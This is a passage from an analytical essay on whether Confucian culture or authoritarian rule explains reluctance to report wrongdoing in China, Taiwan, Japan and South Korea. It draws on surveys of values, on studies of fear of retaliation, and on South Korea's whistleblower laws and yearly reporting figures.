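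Later surveys show larger differences, at least about politics. Wu and Xiao used data from Taiwan in 2014 and the mainland in 2015, taken from the Asian Barometer, a survey series that grew partly out of Shi's 1993 project. They counted how many people leaned towards each of five democratic principles.

| Principle | Mainland China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 69% | 87% |
| Participation | 28% | 71% |
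| Freedom | 24% | 37% |
| Pluralism | 12% | 53% |
| Checks and balances | 44% | 62% |

Pluralism here means that people may form associations without state interference, which is similar to the subject of Shi's statement about interest groups. Non-response can't explain the gap. Even if a quarter of the mainlanders had not answered and Wu and Xiao had excluded them, support for pluralism on the mainland would have risen only to about 16%. Either the Taiwanese had changed since 2002, or Shi's questions failed to detect an existing difference. In any case, people in Taiwan are now much more willing than mainlanders to accept that citizens may organise and take part in politics, and this belief may make it easier for them to justify reporting wrongdoing to an outside body.

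Other researchers object to treating traditional culture as one thing. *Confucian Culture and Democratic Values* (Huang, 2024) divides Confucian values into authoritarianism, familialism, collectivism and harmoniousness. *Traditional Values and Political Trust in China* separates traditional political values from family and social ones and reports that they affect trust in government differently. Shi's results support this objection, since his two norms had opposite effects on complaints.

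### Did communist rule change Chinese norms?

Shi's surveys suggest that China is slightly more traditional than Taiwan, the opposite of what we would expect if Mao's campaigns had destroyed Confucian norms. The surveys can't show what the campaigns did at the time, because Shi had no comparable survey from before 1949 and his first came 17 years after Mao's death. Norms may have weakened and then recovered. Chai (2025) analysed three rounds of the Asian Barometer on the mainland, the last from around the end of the 2010s, and found no decline in traditional attitudes to the family. The questions included whether people should obey their parents and whether wives should obey their mothers-in-law.

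Communist rule did change who was entitled to deference. Tan, in *Socialism qua Civilisation Encounters the Confucian Tradition*, studied a village in Hunan province and concluded that socialism had completely changed its hierarchy, because people's rank came to depend mainly on political criteria. Villagers could have kept deferring to superiors even as the superiors changed. This matters for whistleblowing because deference to the Party could strongly affect what an employee does about a state secret, while deference to a father or a clan elder may have little effect.

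It may also have changed how people respond to Confucianism as an idea. This is consistent with the experiment by Liu, Meng and Wang, in which reminders of Confucianism affected mainland and Taiwanese participants differently. The participants made choices with real money at stake, and the reminders also made the mainlanders less averse to losses.

These results are consistent with Shi's. His statements don't include Confucius's name, so a mainlander could agree with all of them and still react negatively to it.

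### Japan and South Korea

Shi's book doesn't cover Japan or South Korea, but the GLOBE project, an international study of culture and leadership, does. GLOBE's *Confucian Asia* places all four societies in one cultural group with Hong Kong and Singapore and describes the group as accepting differences in power and status. In the 1990s, GLOBE researchers asked middle managers to rate how people in their society actually behave, on scales from 1 to 7. The scales include power distance, which is acceptance of unequal power, and two kinds of collectivism. Institutional collectivism is how far organisations and leaders encourage loyalty to the group, and in-group collectivism is mostly about pride and closeness in families.

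| | Power distance | Institutional collectivism | In-group collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Taiwan | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| South Korea | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Japan | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| United States | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

China and Taiwan are within 0.2 points of each other on all three scales, which fits Shi's findings. South Korea has the steepest hierarchy. Japan differs from the other three in that its family ties are closer to the American level, but its organisations put strong pressure on people to put the group first. Surprisingly, power distance hardly separates East Asia from the United States. The average for all the societies in the study was about 5.2, and only South Korea is clearly above it. Managers may have been judging their society by local standards, which would hide some of the difference. Even so, loyalty to the group is more likely to be what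 the four societies have in common than unusual deference, which the scores give little support for.

Evidence about conflict avoidance comes mainly from students. *Harmony, Hierarchy and Conservatism* (Zhang et al., 2005) surveyed 1,631 college students in the four societies. Overall, the students valued harmony between people most, followed by hierarchy in relationships and then traditional conservatism. Students in China rated both harmony and hierarchy higher than the other three groups did, which is further evidence against the idea that communism left China less Confucian than its neighbours. Students are younger and better educated than most employees, but they are a reasonable guide to people who go on to work in research or engineering.

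In the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten Japanese say that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, one of the lowest shares among the dozens of countries covered. The Japanese version asks about respect for "authority and power", which may make people less likely to agree. Someone could also decline to call greater respect a good thing because they think people already respect authority enough. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that Japanese employees stay silent because they love hierarchy.

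### How far the culture is shared

People in China and Taiwan give similar survey answers about parents, elders and the group, and differ mostly on politics, so comparing the two is useful. Japan and South Korea belong in the same broad category, but they differ from China, and from each other, in ways that could affect the reporting of wrongdoing.

Because the Taiwanese are slightly less inclined to put the group first, they might report somewhat more than the Chinese even under the same government. A simple comparison would then exaggerate the effect of the regime. Shi's results allow a rough estimate of how much. If the share of people with individual-centred norms were 10 points higher in Taiwan, and such people were 20 points more likely to act (the gap Shi found between the extremes on the mainland), culture would account for 0.10 × 20 = 2 points of any difference in reporting. If the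 difference in norms were as large as the 40-point gap in support for pluralism, culture would account for 8 points. Both figures assume that norms affect insiders' reports as much as they affect citizens' complaints. The second may also be too high, because democracy itself could have made the Taiwanese more pluralist.

The bias is probably in the opposite direction for South Korea. If a steeper hierarchy keeps employees quiet, Koreans will report less than they would with Chinese norms, and the comparison will understate the effect of the Chinese regime. But deference could also encourage reports to superiors, as it encouraged complaints in Shi's surveys, so the direction of the bias is less certain for internal reporting.

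Japan's measured norms don't predict how willing its employees are to report misconduct. Japanese people have looser family ties than the Chinese and little enthusiasm for authority, yet in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey, Japanese employees were less likely to report misconduct. Their silence may have more to do with the firm than with inherited norms. Shi argued that the people someone deals with every day influence behaviour more than national culture does. If he was right, an insider's willingness to report depends heavily on what colleagues in the same office or laboratory would think, which national surveys about family relationships are a poor way to measure.

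## Surveys of willingness to report and fear of retaliation

Many researchers ask employees how likely they are to report misconduct, or give them a vignette, a short invented case such as a colleague who takes a bribe, and ask what they would do. Researchers can use the same vignette in several countries, which avoids comparing accounting fraud in Japan with state secrets in China. But the answers describe intentions, and people who say they would report may not do so.

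### China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States

In *A Comparative Study of the Whistleblowing Activities*, Clark, Wang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,541 working adults in China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States. The sample includes a Confucian autocracy (China), a Confucian democracy (Taiwan), a non-Confucian autocracy (Russia) and a non-Confucian democracy (the United States), which helps separate culture from regime type. The Americans were the most willing to report and the least afraid of retaliation.

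| | Culture alone predicts | Regime alone predicts | Willingness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | Highest |
| Taiwan | Low | High | Lower than in the United States |
| Russia | High | Low | Lower than in the United States |
| China | Low | Low | Lower than in the United States |

Culture alone can't explain why Russians were less willing than Americans to report wrongdoing, and regime type alone can't explain why the Taiwanese were also less willing. Perhaps both matter, and either is enough to make people reluctant, or the United States may be unusual. Under American law, some whistleblowers receive large rewards, and since 2002 listed companies have had to give employees a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities because it covers only one country for each combination of culture and regime type.

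Clark and colleagues stress the contrast between the Americans and everyone else. This gives little support to the regime explanation, at least for ordinary misconduct at work. A large gap between China and Taiwan would have been evidence for it.

The clearest survey evidence for culture concerns guanxi, or personal ties, which affected willingness to report more among the Chinese and Taiwanese than among the Americans and Russians. This difference matches Confucian heritage rather than regime type. It suggests that people in China and Taiwan distinguish more between reporting a friend and reporting a stranger, which doesn't mean they are unwilling to report anyone. The wrongdoer's position influenced Americans, Chinese and Taiwanese more than Russians, so paying attention to rank is not unique to Confucian societies.

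An earlier survey of China, Taiwan and the United States, *A Comparative Study of the Propensity of Whistle-Blowing* (Hwang, Chen and colleagues, 2014), also found that Americans were the most willing to report wrongdoing and that guanxi mattered more to the Chinese and Taiwanese. The Chinese and Taiwanese were more influenced than the Americans by the sum of money involved and the harm to companies and society. In the model of an insider's decision, they gave more weight to G, the value of stopping the wrongdoing. Their reluctance therefore seems to depend on the case, and serious harm might overcome it. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accounting researcher Blair Staley worked on both and each team wrote its own questionnaire.

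Zhuang, Thomas and Miller (2005), in *Examining Culture's Effect on Whistle-Blowing and Peer Reporting*, found that Chinese participants were more likely than Canadians to report a peer. A general cultural reluctance to inform on others would predict the opposite. But someone who reports a peer to a superior is not defying authority, and may be protecting the group from a member who has let it down. The result fits Shi's finding that deferential people in China were more willing to complain to officials. A political system that has often asked people to report on one another may also have contributed. The result does not show how readily the same participants would report a superior or report wrongdoing outside the organization.

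### Confucian values among South Korean officials

These comparisons between countries attribute a difference to culture without measuring anyone's values. In August 2003, Park and colleagues measured values by giving 343 officials in five South Korean city halls a questionnaire that asked how strongly they agreed with 17 statements based on Confucius's five relationships. On a scale from 1 to 5, the officials' average willingness to report was 3.01 for internal reporting and 2.42 for external reporting. They thought well of whistleblowing in general (3.82) but expected to suffer for it (3.67).

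The next table shows how much willingness to report changed when support for each Confucian value rose by one point and the other measured influences stayed the same. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them.

| Relationship | Internal reporting | External reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Father and son | −0.26* | −0.24* |
| Ruler and subject | +0.35* | +0.14 |
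| Husband and wife | +0.11* | +0.30* |
| Old and young | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Friends | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Officials more devoted to their parents were less willing to report, as the cultural explanation predicts, while those more loyal to the ruler were more willing to report internally. The survey measured loyalty to the ruler with statements calling for obedience to the organisation's decisions and respect for national authority "no matter what". Park and colleagues had expected loyalty to encourage reporting, because Confucian tradition praised subjects who told the ruler he was wrong. The effects of the five relationships largely cancel out, so an official who scored a full point higher on all five would be about 0.1 points more willing to report, inside or outside the organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by opponents of South Korea's 2001 law that Confucian ethics and whistleblowing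 are incompatible.

But the statements about fathers and sons covered honouring ancestors and giving parents the best room and food, and someone could do all of that and still report a dishonest boss. Officials' answers to these statements were also not very consistent, with a consistency score of 0.52 when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Devotion to parents had almost no correlation with internal reporting (−0.03) before adjusting for the other influences.

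The results for views on husbands and wives are stranger. Officials who thought that men should stay out of the kitchen were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but also more likely to say they would keep silent about it. The correlation with silence (0.34) was stronger than those with internal (0.21) and external reporting (0.18). Some officials probably tended to agree with any statement they read. This tendency may also have inflated the apparent effect of loyalty to the ruler, which was correlated with both internal reporting (0.29) and silence (0.21). The survey therefore doesn't prove that Confucian values encourage reporting, but it gives even less support to the idea that they prevent it.

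Horizontal collectivism, which stresses equality, increased willingness to report both internally and externally, while vertical collectivism made no significant difference. Officials who said their co-workers' well-being was important to them were therefore no more likely to keep quiet, perhaps because wrongdoing often harms co-workers.

Length of service affected willingness to report externally almost as much as the most influential of the five Confucian values, the one about husbands and wives. Each extra year of service lowered that willingness by 0.037 points, so an official with 20 more years would score 0.74 lower. Length of service had no significant effect on internal reporting. Long-serving officials had more to lose, and they had also begun their careers under authoritarian presidents. Neither influence is a Confucian value, and the survey can't separate their effects.

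### Colleagues, employers and outside bodies

*Determinants of Whistleblowing Intention* describes a much larger survey, of 5,706 South Korean central government officials. Chang, Wilding and Shin tested five possible influences: attitude to whistleblowing, knowledge of the procedure, support from colleagues, support from the organisation, and perceived protection against retaliation. All five increased willingness to report. Support from colleagues and the organisation had the largest effects, and perceived protection against retaliation had the smallest.

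This suggests that social costs matter more than the risk of punishment. Those costs are not necessarily a product of Confucian culture, since colleagues' support also matters in Ercole's model of a British hospital. The weak effect of protection may also mean that few officials believed in it, because those who came forward still often lost their jobs.

Chang and colleagues also recount a 1999 survey of 389 Seoul city officials, conducted two years before the anti-corruption law. In it, 57% said they would report corruption outside the organisation if it continued after they had tried to fix it. But 47% called such reports undesirable, and 52% said the first thing whistleblowing brought to mind was distrust among colleagues. Some officials must therefore have been prepared to report externally even though they disapproved of it.

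Accountants in Japan seem to find that belief harder to overcome. Horiguchi, Haniffa and Hudaib (2024) found in *Whistleblowing intentions by public accountants in a non-Western society* that several influences affected internal reporting, including a sense of personal responsibility and support from the organisation. None of the personal influences tested had a significant effect on external reporting, which the accountants saw as betrayal or rebellion. But they also feared being punished through lawsuits, even though Japan is a democracy with independent courts. The survey supports the cultural explanation for reluctance to report externally, but it doesn't rule out ordinary caution.

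The accountants who expected reporting to harm them more were also more willing to report internally. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to Japanese work culture. Another possibility is that people who have seriously considered reporting have a clearer idea of how it would harm them.

Yang and Xu (2020), in *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry*, surveyed 471 bank employees in nine organisations in China. The more employees feared retaliation, the more willing they were to report externally. Fear of retaliation predicted this willingness better than ethical orientation, professional identity or trust in a supervisor did. It did not outweigh those factors in the same way for internal reporting.

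The result makes sense if the employees feared their bosses more than the state. A bank clerk who expects the branch manager to punish an internal report has a reason to go to the regulator instead. Fear of an employer can therefore lead people to report to an outside body even under an authoritarian government, provided that the body wants such reports. Authoritarian deterrence requires people to fear the state itself, and questionnaires that ask only about "retaliation" do not show whom they fear.

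### Intentions and actions

People may not act as they say they would. In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) compared intentions to report wrongdoing with actual reporting in a single survey. In 2017 he asked 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff in China, Germany and Russia whether they had ever suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current workplace. Nearly one in five had, and they said whether they had reported it and what they had feared at the time. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

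The 935 people who answered about an imagined case rated their likelihood of reporting it at 3.35 on average, between undecided and fairly likely. Of the 233 who answered about a real case, about 42% had reported it. Oelrich's analysis, which counts a real report as 5 and silence as 1, gives this second group an average of 2.70. People seem to overestimate their willingness to report.

One reason appears to be that they underestimate the effect of fear. Oelrich measured fear of retaliation on a five-point scale. Each extra point of fear lowered the score for reporting by 0.08 in the imagined cases and by 0.32 in the real ones. The drop in the real cases amounts to 8 percentage points off the chance of reporting, so an employee with the greatest fear would be about 32 percentage points less likely to report than one with the least.

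However, fear may not matter four times as much in real decisions as in imagined ones. Real decisions could score only 1 or 5, so their scores were more spread out than those for imagined cases, which makes any effect look larger. Relative to the spread in each group, fear mattered a little over twice as much in real decisions. In one analysis that kept only people who had called an imagined report very likely or very unlikely, fear mattered almost equally in both groups. People who stayed silent may also have exaggerated their past fear to justify themselves.

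Oelrich's measure of fear combined worries about consequences at work, about whether the employer would keep the reporter's identity confidential, and about whether anyone would investigate properly. Because the last worry is a fear that reporting would be futile, some of the effect may come from p, the chance that a report will stop the wrongdoing, rather than from the probability or severity of punishment.

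Even so, other surveys probably understate the effect of fear. Fear had no significant effect on willingness to report among the officials Park and colleagues studied, and protection mattered least in the larger South Korean survey. Both surveys asked about hypothetical reports. Park and colleagues estimated that each extra point of fear lowered willingness to report externally by 0.12. Doubling that estimate, a rough correction based on Oelrich's results, would make fear about as important as devotion to parents. Some surveys seem to show that colleagues matter more than punishment, perhaps partly because respondents find it hard to imagine being punished.

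Oelrich found no significant difference in actual reporting between China, Germany and Russia. If regime type strongly affected reports of company fraud, Germans should have reported more, but the comparison is weak. If the 233 people were divided evenly, each country would have about 78, and a gap of up to 16 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Oelrich also adjusted for fear and for companies' compliance measures, such as training, codes of conduct and officers who enforce the rules. If an authoritarian government reduces reporting by making employees afraid, adjusting for fear removes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to detect.

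Employees at companies with compliance measures were more likely to report wrongdoing, in both real and hypothetical cases, but they were no less afraid. About half of the German employees knew of a compliance officer and a code of conduct at their company, compared with about a quarter in China and Russia. How companies are run could therefore explain part of any difference in reporting between these countries, and that part would shrink if Chinese companies adopted the same measures.

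### Fear among the public in 2020

Surveys of the public cover more countries but provide less information about insiders. Transparency International (2017), an anti-corruption campaign group, found that people in the Asia-Pacific region almost never reported corruption, mainly because they feared retaliation. For a survey published in 2020, the group asked nearly 20,000 people in 17 Asian countries and territories whether ordinary people could report corruption without fear or would risk retaliation, and how likely the authorities were to act against a corrupt official. Lee's *Global Corruption Barometer (GCB) 2020 Results Analysis* gives the East Asian results.

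| | Fear retaliation | Can report without fear | Expect official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 67% | 33% | 43% |
| Japan | 56% | 40% | 63% |
| Taiwan | 56% | 44% | 60% |
| China | No figure given | No figure given | 77% |

*Global Corruption Barometer Asia 2020* (Vrushi, 2020) puts the share of South Koreans who fear retaliation at 69%. The two publications also differ by a percentage point or two on other questions, perhaps because they weight the answers differently. With about 1,000 people interviewed in each of the three democracies, the margin of error is about 3 points, so South Koreans were clearly more afraid than the Japanese or Taiwanese.

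Neither publication gives a figure for fear of retaliation in China, although Vrushi lists only Vietnam as a place where interviewers did not ask about it. Other results allow a rough estimate. Vrushi reports that majorities said they could report without fear only in Myanmar, the Philippines and Malaysia, so at most half of Chinese respondents said so. The countries named as especially fearful are South Korea, India and Bangladesh, with India and Bangladesh both at 63%, which suggests that the Chinese figure was no higher than 63%. Hardly any Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to other questions. If the same was true here, between about half and 63% of them feared retaliation, which would put China close to Japan and Taiwan and below South Korea.

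Cambodia's results also show that these answers depend little on regime type. Its courts dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, yet according to Transparency International Cambodia, 57% of people feared retaliation and 38% thought citizens could report without fear. These figures are almost the same as Japan's.

The survey also gives some indirect evidence about guanxi. In China, 32% of people who had used public services in the past year had relied on a personal connection, compared with 18% in South Korea, 13% in Taiwan and 4% in Japan. China and Taiwan share the idea of guanxi, but the Taiwanese seem to need it less when they deal with the state. If people are more reluctant to report those who have done them favours, the quality of public services may affect how much guanxi discourages reporting. Part of what looks like culture in China would then be a result of how it is governed.

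### Why stated fear does not follow regime type

People in every country can lose a job or a friend by reporting wrongdoing, and most retaliation comes from employers and colleagues. In an autocracy the state may also punish them, but a respondent who has in mind a bribe at the local clinic may not expect the state to get involved. In China the central government often wants to hear about such bribes. A survey question about corruption in general therefore misses the cases where regime type should matter most.

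Among the three democracies, fear of retaliation is greatest where people have the least confidence in the institutions that might protect them. According to Lee, 57% of South Koreans trusted the courts, compared with 78% of people in Japan and 75% in Taiwan, and the results for the police were similar. Free elections evidently don't guarantee that people will expect a fair hearing. Three countries are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the regime explanation if independent, trusted courts matter more than voting.

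A free press may make people more afraid of retaliation. South Korean newspapers can report that a whistleblower has lost a job, while Chinese censors can suppress a similar story. People in a democracy may therefore know more about retaliation even if they do not face more of it.

The survey also measured how many people were afraid, but not what they were afraid of. In the model of an insider's decision, the expected punishment is its probability multiplied by its severity, q × L. If, using invented figures, insiders in one country face a 67% chance of a punishment with a severity of 30, and those in another face a 55% chance of one with a severity of 200, the expected punishment is about 20 in the first country and 110 in the second. Fewer people in the second country would call themselves afraid, but insiders there would have much more reason to keep quiet.

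Surveys of people who have reported misconduct are just as hard to interpret. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's latest survey, 53% of Americans and 58% of Germans who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, compared with 38% of Russians. In PR Newswire's 2018 release *Global Workplace Survey*, China had the lowest rate of the countries covered, at 29%. The rates are also unstable. The American rate fell from 71% to 53% between 2020 and 2022, too quickly for any change in culture or regime type to explain.

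Low rates of retaliation can result from fear. Suppose that 100 employees in each of two countries see misconduct. In the first country, 60 report it and 30 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 50%. In the second, employees report only the 20 cases that look safe, and 6 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 30%. The second country appears safer for whistleblowers, but only because employees there do not report the riskier cases.

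The Japanese employees IBE surveyed seldom spoke up, but those who did were among the least likely to suffer retaliation. Japanese employees were also the least likely to know of a confidential way to report misconduct at their organisation, and those who had reported were less satisfied than average with what happened next. Many may stay silent because they don't know where to go or don't expect much to come of reporting, even if they are not unusually afraid of punishment or unusually loyal to the group.

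### How wary answers affect the Chinese results

Chinese respondents were more confident than any of their neighbours that officials would act on a report. They may have been right, since the Communist Party has punished many corrupt officials. But they may also have been reluctant to criticise the government to a stranger on the telephone by saying that the authorities would do nothing. In China, 84% approved of the government's efforts against corruption. Vrushi raises the same doubt about such approval in general, which could reflect real progress or a reluctance to blame the government under authoritarian rule.

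Chinese respondents gave some unflattering answers. In Lee's figures, 63% said that corruption in government was a big problem, compared with 56% of South Koreans. Vrushi reports that 28% of those who had used public services admitted to paying a bribe. But these answers were safer than they might seem, because the Party's own leaders say that corruption is a serious problem. A respondent could agree with them without saying that the Party is failing to deal with it.

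Concealment could explain the whole gap between China's 77% and Taiwan's 60% only if more than one in five of the Chinese respondents who said that officials would act were hiding their real opinion. That is possible, given evidence that the trust people in China report in surveys is unrelated to the trust they show in tests that are harder to fake. If they also concealed their fear, the true level of fear in China would be higher than its neighbours' figures suggest.

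Wary employees in China may overstate their willingness to report wrongdoing. The government encourages people to report corruption and dangerous products, so "yes, I would report it" is the approved answer as well as the admirable one. This could hide an effect of regime type even when the questions are about ordinary misconduct. In a survey about exposing the state, the approved answer would be no, and willing insiders would have good reason to lie.

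Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without identifying themselves. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would be afraid to report an official". For example, if the first group averaged 1.5 true statements and the second 2.1, the difference would mean that about 60% of people are afraid. A list experiment could supply the missing figure for the Chinese public. Asking the staff of a secret state programme whether they would expose it would require access that the programme's managers have strong reasons to refuse.

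## Official records of reports before and after reform

Government agencies' files record the reports people actually made, rather than what they tell surveys they would do. South Korea's files are especially useful because its parliament changed the rules on whistleblowing in 2001 and 2011. Opponents of the first law predicted that whistleblowing would not suit a Confucian society. If they were right, few Koreans should have used either law.

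### South Korea's first law

A few insiders exposed wrongdoing by the South Korean state before any such law protected them. In 1990, under the first president elected after the protests of 1987, Lee Moon-ok, an official at the government's audit board, told a newspaper that his superiors had stopped an inquiry into the land holdings of big companies. Prosecutors arrested him for leaking official secrets, and he was finally acquitted in 1996. In 1992 an army lieutenant, Lee Ji-moon, revealed that officers were pressing soldiers to vote for the ruling party. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but both men came forward soon after democratisation and about a decade before the law, which fits the regime explanation.

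The 2001 law covered corruption involving public officials. It set up a commission that later became part of the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC), which receives reports, protects the people who make them and pays rewards. According to *Strengthening Whistleblower Protections*, Open Government Partnership's review of South Korea's reform promises, corruption reports to the ACRC rose from 2,529 in 2011 to 6,853 in 2023, and such reports led to the prosecution of 5,579 people and disciplinary action against 5,592 between 2002 and the end of 2023. Koreans did use the law, although these totals don't show how many of them were reporting their own colleagues.

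### How the 2011 Act works

South Korea's Protection of Public Interest Reporters Act, in force since 30 September 2011, extended whistleblower protection to private companies. It covers public-interest reports, meaning reports of violations of listed statutes that protect health, safety, the environment, consumers, competition and similar interests. The government counts 180 statutes on the original list, while *공익신고제도의 개선 방안에 관한 연구* (이, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the system's weaknesses, counts 169. Parliament has lengthened the list several times, to 279 statutes in 2016, 467 in 2020 and 495 in January 2025, when it added laws on the national budget and local subsidies. By November 2025 there were 497, according to *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (IAACA, 2025), slides from an international association of anti-corruption agencies.

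A list of statutes leaves gaps however long it grows, and an employee who discovers something harmful has to work out whether it breaks one of nearly 500 statutes. British law instead protects reports about broad kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes and dangers to health. 이 also cites Lee Ji-moon's recent argument that President Yoon's declaration of martial law in December 2024 showed how rarely people report wrongdoing inside closed, high-risk organisations.

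Anyone who learns of an actual or likely violation may report it. Asia Economy's *Activation of Proxy Reporting and Expansion of Whistleblower Rewards* lists investigators, administrative agencies and the ACRC among the bodies that take reports. Newspapers are not among the protected recipients, so the Act does not protect an insider who goes straight to a journalist. The ACRC checks the reports it receives and passes them to the body with the power to investigate.

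People who report must normally give their names, but since 2018 an insider has been able to report through a lawyer, who files in the lawyer's own name and is the only person who knows the client's identity. The ACRC pays the lawyer's fee. In News 1st's *Heard About Korea's 'No Name, No Fear' System?* (2026), an ACRC official calls confidentiality the first layer of protection. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity without consent faces up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $36,000). In one case that IAACA describes, a compliance officer reported the head of an asset management company for investing in a firm in which his wife had a stake. The head told staff that the officer had reported him, and the ACRC referred the head to prosecutors.

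An employee who suffers retaliation can ask the ACRC to order the employer to reinstate them, cancel a punishment or pay lost wages. For example, when a private school disciplined a teacher who had reported its chairman for wasting money, the ACRC ordered the school to cancel the punishment and pay the teacher a withheld allowance. An employer who ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, twice a year.

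Proving why an employer dismissed someone is difficult, so the law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within two years of the report. The ACRC's *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), a commentary on the Act, cites a Seoul High Court ruling that makes this presumption hard to overcome. Under the ruling, the employer must show a clear reason for the punishment that would have existed even without the report and all the events surrounding it. This prevents a company from provoking a quarrel over the report and then dismissing the employee for quarrelling.

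Insiders have often taken part in the wrongdoing or promised to keep their employer's secrets. The ACRC can ask a court to reduce their punishment. One employee who had helped to hide an industrial accident and then reported it had the fine halved and suspended. According to *Anti-Corruption 2026* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a public-interest report does not count as a breach of a duty of confidentiality, and the accused cannot sue the reporter for damages over it.

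The ACRC pays compensation, rewards and relief money. Compensation is a share of the money the state recovers because of a report, and only insiders can claim it. The ACRC can pay a reward of up to 500 million won even when the state recovers nothing. Relief money covers medical bills, lost wages and similar costs. Moon's *Expansion of Public Interest Report Compensation* reports that a 2021 amendment extended relief to all litigation costs caused by a report. According to *Anti-Corruption 2025* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), amendments passed in February 2024 removed the 3 billion won limit on compensation and provided for insiders' legal fees. Compensation can now reach 30% of the sum recovered.

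Kim and colleagues mention a more recent requirement that agencies receiving or transferring a report tell people about the available protection. Other authorities raised their own rewards in 2026. From 26 May, the Financial Services Commission's *Revised Rules on Whistleblower Reward and Strengthened Sanctions on Accounting Fraud* (2026) abolished the limits on rewards for reporting market manipulation and false accounts. The competition authority followed on 18 June with rewards of up to 10% of the fines it collects. A calculation in Asia Economy's *Cap on Rewards for Reporting Collusion Abolished* puts the maximum reward in a wheat flour case at 67.1 billion won, or nearly $50 million.

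Two further plans concern reports against the state. In February 2026 the CIO, which investigates crimes by senior officials, published a draft rule for a centre where insiders could accuse such officials anonymously (*고위공직자범죄 내부고발 익명신고의 접수 및 처리 등에 관한 규칙안 입법예고*, 2026). In July the ACRC announced that it would seek a general law to protect people who report wrongdoing and the power to investigate the accused directly, according to Shin & Kim's *공직자의 민간부문 부정청탁 금지 등* (2026).

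### The yearly figures

According to Moon's *10 Years of the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act*, public bodies received about 13.76 million public-interest reports in the Act's first ten years and processed about 12.85 million. Two in three led officials to confirm a suspected violation. The resulting penalties totaled about 1.63 trillion won ($1.2 billion), and the people who reported received about 10.45 billion won in all. The number of reports per year rose from 418,182 in 2011 to 1,663,445 in 2018 and 2,800,892 in 2019, according to Moon's *202,000 Public Interest Reports in 2019 Confirmed Suspicions*.

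Only a tiny fraction went to the ACRC. The next table shows the reports it received and the compensation it paid, using data from 이. The payments were often for reports from earlier years.

| Year | Public-interest reports to the ACRC | Compensation payments | Total paid (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (from 30 September) | 292 | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,153 | 32 | 28 |
| 2013 | 2,887 | 319 | 228 |
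| 2014 | 9,130 | 657 | 397 |
| 2015 | 5,771 | 511 | 380 |
| 2016 | 2,611 | 2,476 | 1,604 |
| 2017 | 2,521 | 1,710 | 1,977 |
| 2018 | 3,923 | 277 | 2,214 |
| 2019 | 5,164 | 211 | 1,535 |
| 2020 | 5,546 | 249 | 1,561 |
| 2021 | 4,531 | 138 | 811 |
| 2022 | 3,266 | 99 | 2,256 |
| 2023 | 3,005 | 45 | 814 |
| 2024 | 4,526 | 55 | 1,150 |

The monthly average of public-interest reports rose about two and a half times, from 97 in 2011 to 250 in 2023. Open Government Partnership compares the yearly totals of 292 and 3,005, but this tenfold difference overstates the rise because the law was in force for only three months of 2011.

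The 2014 peak came from President Park Geun-hye's campaign against unsafe food. Her administration opened reporting lines and advertised them, and 5,570 of that year's 9,130 reports were about health. By 2017 the total had fallen by almost three-quarters. Inherited norms can't change that fast, so counts like these partly depend on how actively the government asks for reports.

The decline after 2020 is just as misleading. According to 이, it happened because more public bodies began to take reports themselves. Across all bodies, Asia Economy gives a total of about 18.87 million reports over a more recent five-year period, more than in the first decade.

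### Insiders and traffic reporters

Most of these millions of reports were unrelated to anyone's workplace. In 2019, violations of the Road Traffic Act made up 80.7% of the total, and violations of a law on access for disabled people, such as misuse of parking spaces, made up another 8.8%. The remaining reports numbered about 294,000, fewer than the total for all kinds in 2011. Complaints about drivers could therefore account for all of the sevenfold growth between the two years.

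Smartphones have increased such complaints further. The government's Safety Report app lets people send in photographs or dashcam footage of bad driving, illegal parking and dumped rubbish. Users sent 226,919 reports in 2017 and 12,434,938 in 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Safe Society vs. Surveillance Society*. The 2024 total is nearly as many as all public bodies processed in the Act's first decade. One 37-year-old office worker had reported more than 20 traffic violations in three months, hoping to make society safer. Others worry that the habit of reporting strangers will turn South Korea into a surveillance society.

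Some people report for money. Asia Economy's *Not Wearing Helmets, Hiding License Plates* profiles a man in the city of Sejong who reported 1,900 motorcycle offences in 14 months and earned about 200,000 won ($145) a month. He belonged to a corps that a state transport agency organises, with about 5,000 members a year. The corps reported 1,136,788 offences between 2020 and 2025 (전 2026, *교통안전 공익제보단, 이륜차 법규 위반 6년간 113만 건 제보*), or about 38 a year for each member. South Koreans have a word, formed from "paparazzi", for people who hunt for reportable offences.

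From 2012 to 2017 the ACRC made 5,705 compensation payments, averaging about 0.8 million won ($600). From 2018 to 2024 it made 1,074, averaging 9.6 million won ($7,000). The most likely reason for the change is an amendment, in force since January 2016, that restricted compensation to insiders, though outsiders' older claims would have taken a year or two to clear. If that is the reason, most of the people paid in the early years were outsiders reporting small offences, and the number of insiders who receive compensation is closer to 150 a year.

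No agency publishes a total for insider reports. Even if insiders had made every public-interest report that the ACRC received in 2019, their reports would have made up fewer than two in every thousand across all public bodies. The actual share could be higher because some insiders report to other agencies. The compensation figures don't give an upper limit either, because insiders can't claim compensation if their reports recover no money for the state.

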